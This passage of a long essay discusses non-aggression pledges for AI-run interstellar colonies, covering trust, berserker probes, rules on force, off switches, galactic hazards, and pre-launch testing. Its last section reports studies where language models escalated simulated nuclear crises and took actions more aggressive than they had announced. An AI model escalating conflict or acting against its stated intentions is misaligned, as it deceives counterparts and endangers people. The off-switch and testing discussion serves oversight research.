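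*Proof of Collusion* is more hopeful, suggesting that future AIs might combine mutual proofs of cooperation, cryptography and formal verification of neural networks to trust each other widely. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino shares Cooper and colleagues' doubt about proofs for large neural networks, though a reply questions whether superintelligences will still be large neural networks. Cryptography could at best show that an answer came from a given program, not that the same program controls every launcher.

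The proof would also have to cover every colony. If a neighbour has an independent 99.9% chance of being right about each of 1,000 colonies, it has only a 37% chance of being right about all of them. A colony can also change its code after passing inspection.

A sealed chip could help. It can use a key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it runs, and it can break if anyone opens it. But the neighbour must trust the manufacturer, and strangers have no manufacturer in common. Another contributor to the online discussion proposes that both sides build a new machine together in a neutral place that each can watch. Two colonies could assemble a guard station midway between their stars, from parts that both had examined, and give it control of the border. They would know what the station was running, but would learn nothing more about each other's home computers.

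### Why colonies from the same home start ahead

Groups on Earth can inspect one another's seeds before launch, while the machines are within reach and signals don't take years to arrive. Inspectors could open the hardware, test the AI, and record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. If they are 99.9% sure that a rival's seed carries the pledge, and the pledge has a 1% chance of failing in the first thousand years, the remaining doubt is about 1.1%. To bring doubt about it down from 10% to the same level, a stranger would need a signal that only one aggressor in ten could send.

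Rivals with a shared origin also have to guess less about each other. Nobody knows what share of alien expanders are aggressors, and the 10% above is only an illustration, but rival groups on Earth would know how many seeds left, who built them, and who refused inspection. Spence distinguished signals from indices, which are observable traits that nobody can alter. Once a seed has left, its launch record is an index, provided the record-keepers were honest. The record would not show later changes, such as a rival capturing the seed on arrival.

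### The case that belief is unattainable

Offensive realism, a school of international relations, holds that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and must plan for the worst. Yoder and Haynes summarize its reasoning as a "Goldilocks problem" in which friendly gestures are too dangerous even for peaceful states when states feel insecure, but easy enough for aggressors to copy when states feel safe.

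Space colonization makes it harder for an AI to prove that it is peaceful. A patient aggressor could justify giving up almost any amount of resources now to appear peaceful if it expected to gain a neighbour's whole system in 10,000 years, so a sacrifice that would deter an impatient aggressor hardly helps the neighbour tell peaceful AIs from aggressive ones. The neighbour may also risk extinction if it trusts the wrong AI, in which case a 1% doubt can be enough to justify a strike.

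The best reply to the pessimists is that a neighbour needs only enough confidence in the pledge to make waiting better than striking. If strikes between established colonies work 90% of the time, the neighbour can tolerate almost 10% doubt about the pledge, so a modest signal or even none would be enough. The pessimists have the stronger argument when the colonies are strangers with highly reliable weapons, because no signal in the table is both hard for a patient aggressor to copy and easy to read from another star.

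A pledge prevents attacks by the colony that keeps it, even if rivals do not believe it. If two neighbours each independently have a 20% chance of striking out of fear, the chance that at least one strikes is 36%. Binding one of them with a pledge lowers this to 20%, even if the other never learns of it. A primitive civilization gains the most, since it cannot defend itself and may not know that the colony exists. The colony's restraint also builds a record that later neighbours can see. Until that record exists, a hostile neighbour that doubts the pledge still has to prepare for a first strike, which gives the colony some protection.

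## Keeping defences against hostile replicators

A pledge gives no protection against an attacker that wants nothing from its victims and fears no punishment. Fred Saberhagen's science fiction stories, which first appeared in 1963, describe the extreme case, in which a war between two alien races has left behind robotic warships that try to destroy all life and build more of themselves. Saberhagen called them berserkers, and the name now covers any self-replicating machine made to destroy other civilizations.

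David Brin, a scientist and novelist, brought the idea into the scientific literature in 1983 with a review of explanations for the absence of aliens. According to a lecturer's summary, *The 'Great Silence'*, he reasoned that if one civilization in 10,000 were paranoid or xenophobic enough to release "deadly probes", the probes could destroy every other civilization soon after it discovered radio. The sky would then be silent even if life were common and star travel easy. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* cites an optimistic estimate of 42,000 communicating civilizations in the Milky Way, of which about four would have released such probes at Brin's rate. In *Xenology*, Brin also considers that a civilization might release them by accident.

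Robin Hanson criticized this kind of argument in *On Berserkers*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He complained that *Too Damned Quiet?* presents such killers as worth taking seriously without arguing that any particular scenario is coherent.

### How many guards it would take

The conference poster *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) applied game theory to the deadly probes scenario. A hypothetical case shows how many machines such a scenario might need. Suppose somebody already holds the galaxy and hides guard probes around every star to stop newcomers from spreading. A newcomer then launches 4 billion seeds, about one for every galaxy within reach.

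Suppose also that one guard can stop the whole launch if it is within 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun) of the newcomer's star. If the holder scatters guards at random, with an average of *m* in each sphere of that radius, the chance that a sphere contains none is e<sup>−*m*</sup>. With 7 guards per sphere, only about one newcomer in 1,100 would meet none. If one guard can't stop the launch, the guards have to divide the *N* seeds among them. One compromise is to minimize the sum of the number of guards per sphere, *m*, and the number of seeds each must stop, *N*/*m*, which gives *m* = √*N*. For 4 billion seeds, that means about 63,000 guards per sphere, each stopping about 63,000 seeds.

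The next table shows what it would take to guard 100 billion stars if each guard weighed 15 tons, like Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion seed.

| What the guards must do | Guards per star | Total mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One guard stops the launch | 7 | Mars's moon Phobos |
| Each guard stops 63,000 seeds | 63,000 | A tenth of the dwarf planet Ceres |
| One guard for every seed | 4 billion | The Earth |

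Any civilization that held a galaxy would have the resources for this, but timing is a bigger problem. The launches in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan take between half an hour and six hours. A guard 50 AU away would see the first seed leave only after the last one had gone, because light takes seven hours to cover that distance. To stop the launch, the guard would have to act during the 31 years of preparation, when the newcomer is only taking a planet apart to build solar collectors. Peaceful civilizations build those too, so the guard would be attacking on suspicion.

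Rival species of probe might also compete for the same space, with each side gaining by building more. A textbook contest model shows how wasteful this can be. Suppose two sides compete for a prize, and each wins a share equal to its share of all the probes built. Each side's best choice is then to spend a quarter of the prize's value on probes. Each gets half the prize, as it would have if neither had built any, but together they have used up half its value.

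Hostile probes are a weak explanation for the absence of visible aliens. Probes dense enough to stop a newcomer would already be in the Solar System, yet humans have been broadcasting for a century without being attacked. If each side gains by building more, rival species of probe should also become numerous and active, which would make them easier to see. This should reassure a seed's makers, but it is evidence only against hostile probes that are already everywhere, and someone could still release one in the future.

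### Probes that feed on other probes

A berserker need not be designed. A copying error could turn an ordinary probe into one that uses other probes as raw material, which might take less energy than mining and refining its own. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated this on a network of 500 stars. At each star, he applied the equations that biologists use for foxes and rabbits, and probes of both kinds travelled between neighbouring stars. For one star on its own, his main settings give

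d*R*/d*t* = 0.6*R*(1 − *R*/20) − 1.33*RP*

d*P*/d*t* = *RP* − *P*,

where *R* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands, and time is in millions of years. The populations rise and fall over about nine million years, then settle where both equations equal zero. That leaves 1,000 prey and about 430 predators at a star that could support 20,000 prey. On the full network, the populations settled or kept oscillating depending on how much the stars differed, but large numbers of prey survived. Forgan concluded that predation does not explain why we see no probes.

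In his second equation, predators die out without prey. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* objects that a mutated probe could still mine asteroids, as its ancestors did. With that resource added to the equation, the predators multiply whether or not they catch anything. Once they pass a certain number, they destroy the original probes faster than those probes can copy themselves, until none are left. The predators then spread through the galaxy in place of the originals.

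The second model seems closer to what a colony would face, because a machine that can dismantle a probe can probably dismantle a rock. Colonies therefore can't wait for hostile replicators to starve and have to find them early. At the 54-year doubling time in Freitas's design, an intruder that goes unnoticed for 540 years grows about a thousandfold.

Millidge recommends tracking every sizeable concentration of mass or energy in one's territory and neutralising any replicator as soon as it starts gathering material. He thinks this is fairly easy in peacetime and much harder under bombardment. Wiblin, in *war in space*, adds that the system has to work almost perfectly even then, so it needs heavy redundancy. If 1,000 probes arrive and each has a 1% chance of slipping past the sensors, about ten get through. With three independent layers of sensors that each miss 1%, the chance that any get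 through is about one in a thousand.

### The security dilemma

A colony that builds these defences will worry its neighbours. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in 1978 as the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones, and mildest when defence has the advantage and the two can be told apart.

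Defence has a small advantage at best between neighbouring stars, and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. In the earlier example of a projectile fired from 10 light years away, the defender's laser hits it about half a light year out. The same beam would be about 360 times weaker at the neighbour's star, but a colony with enough power could make up the difference and burn the neighbour's habitats.

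A colony could instead build lasers that work only at short range. For example, a laser of 10<sup>15</sup> watts with a mirror one kilometre across could vaporize metal at 50 AU, where its beam is about a third as intense as the light at the Sun's surface. At 10 light years, the beam has spread so much that it is about a ten-thousandth as intense as sunlight on Earth, too weak to threaten neighbours.

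Such a laser is a poorer shield against projectiles, however. If it can't hit a projectile until the projectile is as close as Neptune is to the Sun, it has to push it sideways by about 380 metres per second instead of 0.35, even if the colony has tracked it all the way. The colony could also link thousands of small lasers to focus like one enormous mirror, and a neighbour would find it hard to rule this out from another star. Short-range lasers suit colonies that worry more about intruding replicators than about projectiles.

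*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) starts from Thomas Hobbes's three reasons for fighting: gain, safety and reputation. The security dilemma concerns people who want safety. Whoever drafts the pledge must also expect colonies that want gain and would call their conquests self-defence.

### Four rules for using force

The sample clause in the section on defining an attack lets a colony destroy a weapon in flight. Read literally, it would protect a berserker that has landed on a moon and started mining, because the berserker is no longer in flight and the AI that runs it may count as a thinking being. The pledge therefore needs a further exception, and the table compares four ways to write one.

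| The colony may use force | False alarm | Delay | Pretext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only inside its own territory | Harmless visitors are at risk | Attackers build up just outside | Claim more territory |
| Only after it has suffered damage | An accident can look like an attack | The first blow may be fatal | Stage the damage |
| Against replicators but not their makers | Ordinary seeds look like berserkers | Little, if the colony acts on sight | Call any colony a replicator |
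| In pursuit beyond the border | Pursuers look like invaders | The chase can last decades | Release replicators, then chase them |

If a colony may use force only in its own territory, a berserker can settle at an empty star 10 light years away and grow to more than 600 times its original size in 500 years. It could then bombard the colony without crossing the border. The rule's great advantage is that neighbours who stay in their own territory have nothing to fear from the colony. But they have to agree on the borders, and a colony that wants more freedom to use force has a reason to claim every star within reach.

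Waiting for damage before responding works for a mature colony with scattered habitats, because it will survive the first attack. But if a surprise attack destroys a young colony nine times out of ten, a colony following this rule could respond only one time in ten. An aggressor could also damage one of its own empty hulls and blame a neighbour it wanted to attack.

A rule that protects makers but not their replicators would let an aggressor destroy all of a civilization's colonies as long as it spared the makers' planet, because every colony founded by a seed is itself a self-replicating machine. The rule is attractive because destroying a mindless machine seems to wrong nobody. Even an honest colony would mostly destroy harmless seeds by mistake if berserkers were rare. If one arriving craft in 100 is a berserker and the colony's sensors correctly classify 95% of each kind, only about one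 in six of the craft they flag would be a berserker.

Pursuit stops an intruder from escaping to replicate elsewhere, but it sends the colony's weapons through space belonging to others. If a berserker flees at half the speed of light and the pursuers leave ten years later at 80%, they need almost 17 years to catch it. By then they are 13 light years from home, and any colony along the way has seen a fleet of armed craft approaching. The pursuing colony might even have released the berserker itself as an excuse to send the fleet.

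A drafter can combine the rules so that the weakness of one matters less:

> The colony may disable any machine that builds or copies itself without permission in a star system the colony occupies, after warning it and giving it one year to leave. Elsewhere, the colony may disable only a machine that it has seen destroy an inhabited place. It may not enter an occupied system to do so without the consent of its inhabitants. It may destroy a weapon in flight at any time.

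The warning matters most here because it lets the colony tell lost travellers from berserkers without relying on sensors. An intruder that doubles every 54 years grows by only 1.3% in the year allowed, and a craft that needs longer to refuel could ask for more time. Waiting is riskier if the intruder arrives with weapons ready to fire, though the colony may still shoot down anything it launches.

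A colony could still abuse the clause, because "has seen" rests on what the colony reports from its own telescopes. If it wanted to invade an empty region, it could invent a massacre 50 light years away, and its neighbours would need their own observations to expose the lie. The clause also doesn't permit force against a berserker that is growing at an empty star and has not yet destroyed anyone. Permitting force at that point would mean allowing attacks on suspicion, like those the guards in the hidden-probe scenario would have to make, against machines that may be ordinary settlers.

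### Off switches

A civilization worried about its own replicators could build a way to stop them into their design. The clearest account of how this might work is Ellery's proposal to cap the number of copies. As Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* explains, each machine stores its instructions in a line of magnetic memory cells, with a tail of blank cells at one end. The copying device sits on the first cell and starts copying from the next one, so each generation loses one cell from the tail. Once the tail is used up, the next copy loses part of the instructions themselves. The length of the tail therefore sets the number of generations.

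A tail of three cells would be enough for Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic plan, while a frontier that advances by short jumps might need 25 million. But the tail limits only the number of generations, not the number of copies. A colony one generation short of the limit could still send seeds to 100 billion stars, and each seed could build weapons even if it could not build another seed.

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* advises against a kill code that disables any new probe that has mutated too far to recognize its relatives. If the code ties a probe's search for material to its recognition of relatives, a single error could produce predators that live only on the original probes. The two populations would then oscillate or settle at some level instead of growing exponentially. That is a drawback for explorers who want as many probes as possible,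 mutated or not, but makers who want their colonies to keep a pledge should prefer it to the model's alternative, in which predators that can live on anything replace the colonies altogether.

Neither safeguard can stop a colony that goes wrong without a copying error, so makers might want a radio-controlled off switch. Loyal colonies would keep the switch working, but it would be least useful against the machines makers most need to stop. Berserkers built by strangers would not have it, and a colony that had changed its own goals would probably remove it.

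An enemy who learned the code could then shut down the loyal colonies and leave the hostile ones running. The signal would travel at the speed of light, so nobody would get a warning, and the enemy would not need to aim at anything. In the worked example of a first strike, attacking was worthwhile only with a success rate above 98%, which a stolen code could provide. If the code has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking each century, the chance that it leaks within a million years is 63%.

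The makers can reduce the danger by giving each seed the means to check a signature but not the secret needed to produce one, so that capturing a seed doesn't let anyone forge the signal. They could split the secret among several holders. They should also limit what the signal does. It could ban a colony from launching seeds for a century, with the holders able to renew the ban, and leave its habitats and defensive lasers running. A thief could then halt the colony's expansion until the theft was noticed, and might take some empty stars in the meantime, but the colony could still defend its own system.

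## Keeping peace among colonies descended from Earth

Before launch, makers can negotiate with rival groups on Earth, though not with aliens. Those groups' colonies will probably be among the first neighbours of the makers' own colonies. Makers also design the minds of their own colonies. Even so, some writers expect these related colonies to end up at war.

### The argument that colonies will fight

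The philosopher Phil (now Émile) Torres argued in a 2018 paper in *Futures*, and in a summary for *Nautilus* magazine, that colonies on different worlds could not trust each other. Settlers would evolve apart, as animals on separate islands do, and would redesign their own bodies and brains much faster than evolution could. Their languages, religions and governments would also diverge. Some might doubt that the others were conscious, and so see nothing wrong with hurting them. Because the colonies would understand each other so poorly, even peaceful ones would arm out of fear.

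Hobbes's remedy for the fear of attack was a Leviathan, a government strong enough to stop its subjects from fighting. Torres thinks no such government could work between stars, because its help, limited by the speed of light, would arrive too late. Torres also expects deterrence to fail, because a victim with billions of possible enemies could not tell who had struck it, and new weapons often appear before defences against them. A colony that feared a future attack might therefore strike first.

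In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher reduces Torres's argument to two premises: peace in space requires some sort of Leviathan, a power that restrains colonies that would otherwise attack, and nobody can build one. These premises show only that colonists can't rule out a catastrophic war. Danaher notes that Torres sometimes seems to claim that war is likely, which would need further support. A non-aggression pledge gives a reason to doubt the first premise, because a colony that holds the pledge as one of its own goals doesn't need a Leviathan to restrain it.

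The second premise is stronger. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Kohler concludes that a government can rule only places that its messages reach within about three months. Gottlieb takes this to mean places within about six light months of the capital, though the three-month limit seems to imply half that distance. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, far outside either limit.

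The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković is less worried about delay. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), his reply to Torres, he says that delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live longer. Kohler's figures suggest that the comparison with empires is wrong. Longer lives might help a government that only passes laws, but they would not make a projectile arrive any later.

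### War inside a solar system

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney recommends that humanity give up settling space for at least several centuries. According to Gottlieb, Deudney expects settlement to encourage war, turn asteroid deflection into a weapon, loosen restraints on dangerous technology, help tyrants, create alien-like descendants and produce unforeseen hazards. A reply in The Space Review argues that a strong society of settlements near Earth could reduce some of these threats and make others survivable.

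Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, notes that the book is mostly about our own solar system, and that Deudney seems to consider settling other stars infeasible. The distinction matters because distance affects both how easily colonies can attack each other and whether they can share a government. Within one system, asteroids make practical weapons, but messages take only hours, so a common government is possible. Between stars, a common government is not possible, but weapons take years or decades to arrive. Neither setting therefore combines easy attack with the lack of a common government, though neighbouring stars are close enough that distance gives only modest protection.

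Deudney would answer that a government able to police a whole solar system might become a tyranny. *Is space colonization desirable?*, which excerpts a review of the book, describes an archipelago of suspicious worlds that all have reason to stockpile asteroid bombs but also have room for diplomacy. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, sees no compelling reason to think expansion will make familiar social problems radically worse. He treats it as a continuation of ordinary politics, with serious risks that people can regulate.

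### Whether distance also removes the motive

Danaher thinks isolation should make war less likely. "Why should I care about what my neighbours 200 light years away are doing?" he asks. *Space settlement and the time of perils* compares distant colonies to Bolivia and Bhutan, which never fight because they hardly interact. It also mentions a theory that barriers such as the Amazon have kept South American states at peace partly by leaving them little to fight over.

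Ćirković adds that plunder would be pointless. If colonists had settled 99% of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, a billion would still be unclaimed, and defenders could destroy their own resources before losing them. He thinks anyone who wanted to spread a creed would use radio, which needs far fewer resources than an army.

Distance therefore removes most greed and nearly all everyday friction between colonies, but it does less to reduce fear or hatred of what a neighbour does. Danaher mentions Torres's example of colonists who want to end all suffering by killing everyone who can suffer. Distance would make it harder for them to attack a neighbour, but it wouldn't remove their reason for doing so.

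Ćirković expects aggression to disappear once minds no longer descend from natural selection. This is doubtful, because he also argues that a machine built to make spaceships would beat one built to make paperclips and would fill the universe with its own values, which is natural selection among colonies.

More distant neighbours are also more numerous. Near the Sun there is about one star per 250 cubic light years. Suppose each star has a colony, and a colony 10 light years away has a 1% chance of ever attacking. If that chance falls with the square of distance, the expected number of attackers is about 0.5 among colonies between 10 and 20 light years away, and about 4.5 among those between 10 and 100. If it falls with the fourth power, the expected number is only about 0.5 among all colonies beyond 10 light years. Danaher's objection succeeds only if the motive and the means to attack decline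 that quickly.

### Hazards that could end a whole galaxy's civilization

A colony could harm the others without going to war. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone lists ten hazards that might destroy a civilization of any size. The table gives his guesses for six of them, along with what a pledge could do about each. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

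| Hazard | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization | What a non-aggression pledge can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Stop pledged colonies from releasing them to attack |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Restrain only the AIs that carry it |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Prevent attacks by the colony |
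| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Ban it as a weapon, but not prevent an accident |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | Ban it as a weapon, but not prevent an accident |
| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% | Nothing |

If all ten guesses were independent, they would imply a 99.6% chance that at least one hazard is real and able to end such a civilization. A year later, Stone put that chance at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". These numbers show how worried he is but are not measurements. He also first thought that war favoured attackers and now thinks it favours defenders.

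His argument about accumulating risk doesn't depend on them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Stone quotes, points out that 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries of risk in every century. Tiny risks add up, as with the chance of losing the pledge. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of triggering vacuum decay, the chance that at least one triggered it within a thousand years would be 63%.

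A non-aggression pledge wouldn't prevent accidental vacuum decay, because the colony that causes it isn't attacking anybody. The sample clause's ban on experiments more violent than events common in nature would help, but every colony capable of such experiments would need it. Ćirković considers fear of vacuum decay speculative. He cites a common test under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk. That is usually an asteroid impact, with a probability of about one in 100 million per year. The test was meant for one planet. If 100 billion colonies each took a risk that large with everyone's survival, the expected number of disasters would be 1,000 a year. To keep the total at the asteroid level, each colony's risk would have to stay below one in 10<sup>19</sup> per year.

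### Stone's remedies

In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone argues that catastrophe becomes inevitable when the actors in space are powerful, abundant and divergent, meaning that they act independently and can develop different values. Removing any one of these conditions reduces the danger.

Civilizations could agree that nobody may own enough resources to trigger a galactic catastrophe, and let an enforcer with greater resources stop anyone who exceeds the limit. Stone worries that the enforcer might become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself, and that several civilizations could pool their resources. Enforcement would also conflict with a non-aggression pledge, because the enforcer would have to use force against colonies that have attacked nobody. If the pledge made an exception for enforcers, any aggressor could claim to be enforcing the limit. Stone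 also considers leaving enforcement to neighbours who share a norm, but expects some of the billions of civilizations to reject the norm.

Makers could limit divergence by putting the same AI in every system. Stone notes that the chance of a catastrophe would then be close to either 0 or 1, since all the systems would do roughly the same thing. A central authority could send them news of hazards and revised moral views, but it would be a single point of failure.

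To limit abundance, the home civilization could harvest other systems without letting independent actors live there, or people could live in virtual worlds with no way to affect anything outside. But a harvesting outpost would need an AI that could repair itself and deal with visitors for thousands of years, so it would effectively be a colony.

Stone credits Jacob Watts with a suggestion that fits a pledge better. Every colony would contain a monitor that looked only for dangerous activity, deleted everything else it saw, and alerted others. A local monitor avoids the delay that an enforcer light years away would face. But an alert can't outrun vacuum decay, so the monitor would also need to block any experiment that could trigger it, for example by cutting the power.

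### Banning expansion instead

Robin Hanson expects governments to be tempted by a simpler answer, which is to ban settlement beyond some manageable limit. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he predicts that within a few centuries a strong world government will manage population, economic competition and changes in values. Independent colonies would threaten that control and lower the status of those in charge. Hanson thinks the struggle between such authorities and would-be colonizers could be the great ideological conflict of the future.

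A pledge would not remove the authorities' main reasons for a ban, since a colony that never attacks anyone can still outgrow its home and compete with the industries there. But a total ban might make the remaining launches more dangerous, because only people willing to break the law would send seeds. A government that licensed seeds that carry the pledge would give builders less reason to launch in secret.

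Ćirković argues against preventing colonization merely because colonies would differ from one another, since the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth. A non-aggression pledge restricts what colonies do to others but leaves them free to differ. He also points out that if humanity stays home, any expanding aliens will take the resources it leaves unused.

### What a shared origin gives the drafter

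Colonies from the same home can carry the same pledge text and worked cases, so two of them could settle a dispute by looking up the same case. They can also carry the same archive, so that even if they could no longer understand each other's everyday languages, both could still read the language used at launch, much as European scholars once used Latin. This partly answers Torres's worry about communication, but not the worry about different emotions and values.

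The archive would include launch records and the means to check signatures, which help colonies recognize each other, though a captured seed could still impersonate a relative. It could also contain the frozen copy of the launch-day AI. Identical copies given the same question and facts should usually give the same answer, so two colonies could each consult their own copy without waiting for a message from the other.

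Similar minds also make correlated decisions, which is the basis of evidential cooperation. In the program game, peace gives each side 3, mutual attack gives each 1, and a lone attacker gets 4 while its victim gets 0. If the neighbour makes the same choice with probability *q*, a colony that treats its own choice as evidence of the neighbour's expects 3*q* from holding back and 4 − 3*q* from attacking. Holding back is better if *q* is above two thirds. If *q* starts at 99% and its excess over 50% halves every thousand years as the colonies learn different things, it would fall below two thirds after about 1,560 years. Correlation could therefore help most in the first centuries, when colonies are most vulnerable.

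### What undoes it

Rival states or companies might launch seeds with different AIs and different rules. If ten groups each have an independent 90% chance of adopting the common pledge, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Even if they all adopt it, the agreement may not last. Milligan notes that new agreements and national laws on mining asteroids have called into question whether the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is still relevant, even though the governments involved can communicate almost instantly.

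Some colonizers might leave before anyone has written a pledge. Stone suggests that faster craft could catch up with the first missions and invite the settlers to join a common system of government. If an early seed travels at a tenth of light speed towards a star 10 light years away, a pledged seed travelling at half the speed of light can arrive first if it leaves within 80 years of the early one. It could then explain the pledge to the early seed when it arrives, but could not force it to accept.

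Colonies that start with the same pledge can come to disagree if they update it separately, even if each colony only adds protections. Suppose colonies A and B are 10 light years apart, and both carry the sample clause and the rule that gives intruding machines one year to leave. The clause doesn't specify whether distant comets belong to a star system.

| Year | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Early 500 | To protect possible microbes, B bans the use of planets and moons, and starts settling comets instead. It tells nobody, and sends a seed at half the speed of light to an empty comet one light year from A's star. |
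| Late 500 | A's people have moved into their own comets, so A extends its protected system to one light year and announces the change. |
| Late 510 | B receives the announcement. It tells A about its own revision and orders the seed to leave. |
| Early 518 | The seed lands. A's settlers warn it to leave within a year, but B's text lets it stay. |
| Early 519 | A disables the seed. B's order arrives months later. |
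| Late 520 | B's reply reaches A, which learns, 20 years after its announcement, that the seed was following a different version. |
| Early 528 | B sees that A has disabled its seed. |

Neither colony meant harm, and both could claim to have kept their pledges. But B might now consider A an aggressor, and A might think B used its revision as cover for an invasion.

The drafter could prevent this by making the launch text apply between any two colonies until both have acknowledged a newer version. A and B would each ask their frozen originals whether the comet belonged to A's system, and would probably get the same answer. A colony could still adopt stricter rules for itself immediately, but could not enforce them against a neighbour that hadn't accepted them.

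Each revision that affects neighbours should also take effect only after there has been time for a message and its reply. If A had announced its comet rule in 500 with effect from 530, B could have recalled its seed and still had time to object. Colonies 100 light years apart would need more than 200 years' notice. Sister colonies' machines should likewise have at least the time of a full round trip to leave, instead of one year. At Freitas's doubling time, a seed would grow by only 29% during the 20-year round trip between A and B, so waiting would add little danger unless the seed was armed.

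This arrangement fails if a colony never answers. *Space settlement and the time of perils* predicts that some groups will cut off contact for religious or moral reasons, or to protect themselves from dangerous information. Such a colony could not acknowledge an amendment, so its neighbours would have to apply the pledge as written at launch to it as long as it stayed silent.

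## Testing a pledge before launch

Makers can't repair a pledge after the seed leaves, so they have to find its faults before launch. They can test the error-correcting codes and the factory with ordinary engineering methods, such as flipping bits and breaking parts on purpose. Testing how the AI will treat a neighbour it meets centuries later is much harder. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models played alien civilizations, took part in simulated nuclear crises, or read each other's strategies before acting. None of these experiments gave the models a non-aggression pledge to keep.

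### Simulated encounters

In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play civilizations that were pacifist, militarist or isolationist. In each round, a model decided how its civilization's resources would grow and whether to make a friendly or hostile move, up to a war of annihilation. A second agent rejected any decision that did not fit the civilization's outlook.

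One experiment compared instant messages with messages delayed by distance. Without delays, militarists declared war as soon as they met anyone. With delays, they still attacked less developed neighbours directly, but armed first against equal or stronger ones. The table shows how often the delay changed a civilization's public move.

| Outlook | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pacifist | 9% | 21% |
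| Isolationist | 18% | 49% |
| Militarist | 37% | 62% |

Any test has to include light lag, because a model may behave quite differently when its information is old than when it is fresh.

Xue and colleagues say the wars support Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing ourselves to aliens, but that does not follow, because they had programmed militarists to attack any weaker civilization, a doctrine they call "hard-coded". They named one militarist civilization Three Body, and the model playing it cited "this dark forest universe" as a reason to arm. The model may have been repeating Liu Cixin's novel from its training data. Testers of a seed would need situations that its AI has not read about. They would also have to remove any checker that keeps the AI in character, because otherwise they would be testing the checker.

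Simulated societies of language models are also a poor guide to how human rivals would behave. Across studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate 20–50% of the time. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated.

Makers can't assume that a result for one model holds for the next, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found differences between companies and between generations of models. The study's method is still useful because it set the models against opponents with fixed strategies, so that every model faced the same behaviour. One opponent always cooperated, one never forgave a betrayal, and one defected once and then copied whatever the other side did. For testing a colonizer, the opponent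 that always cooperates matters most, because it stands for a civilization that can't fight back, leaving only the pledge to restrain the AI.

### Simulated crises

Two 2024 studies gave early cause for concern. In one, several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the other, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

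In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action that did not have to match it. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation.

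| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. That is a bad sign for a pledge that will sometimes require a colony to give up stars.

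GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the story, since each scenario had a different story. Still, a model that looked safe in calm conditions did not stay safe under pressure. A colony also faces a deadline when it sees a projectile approaching or thinks its neighbour will soon outgrow it.

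Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than announced. A colony's good behaviour in small matters therefore gives its neighbours only weak evidence of how it will act in large ones. When Claude played a copy of itself, nuclear weapons were in use by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. This was a single game in which the two copies had different roles, but it is evidence against expecting colonies that run the same AI to hold back because they reason alike.

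These rates don't measure how often a model would break a ban, because Payne's models had no rule against using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios about non-proliferation and arms control, which are closer to a pledged colony's situation.

The small number of games also limits what the results show. Claude avoided all-out war in all 14 of its appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself. If its true rate of all-out war were 19%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 14 appearances. After *n* independent trials without a violation, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. A million perfect trials would be consistent with a rate of three in a million. If 100 billion colonies each faced one temptation to attack, that rate would produce 300,000 attacks. Although behavioural tests can expose a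 bad pledge, they can't show that a pledge is reliable enough for a whole galaxy.

### Games in which players read each other

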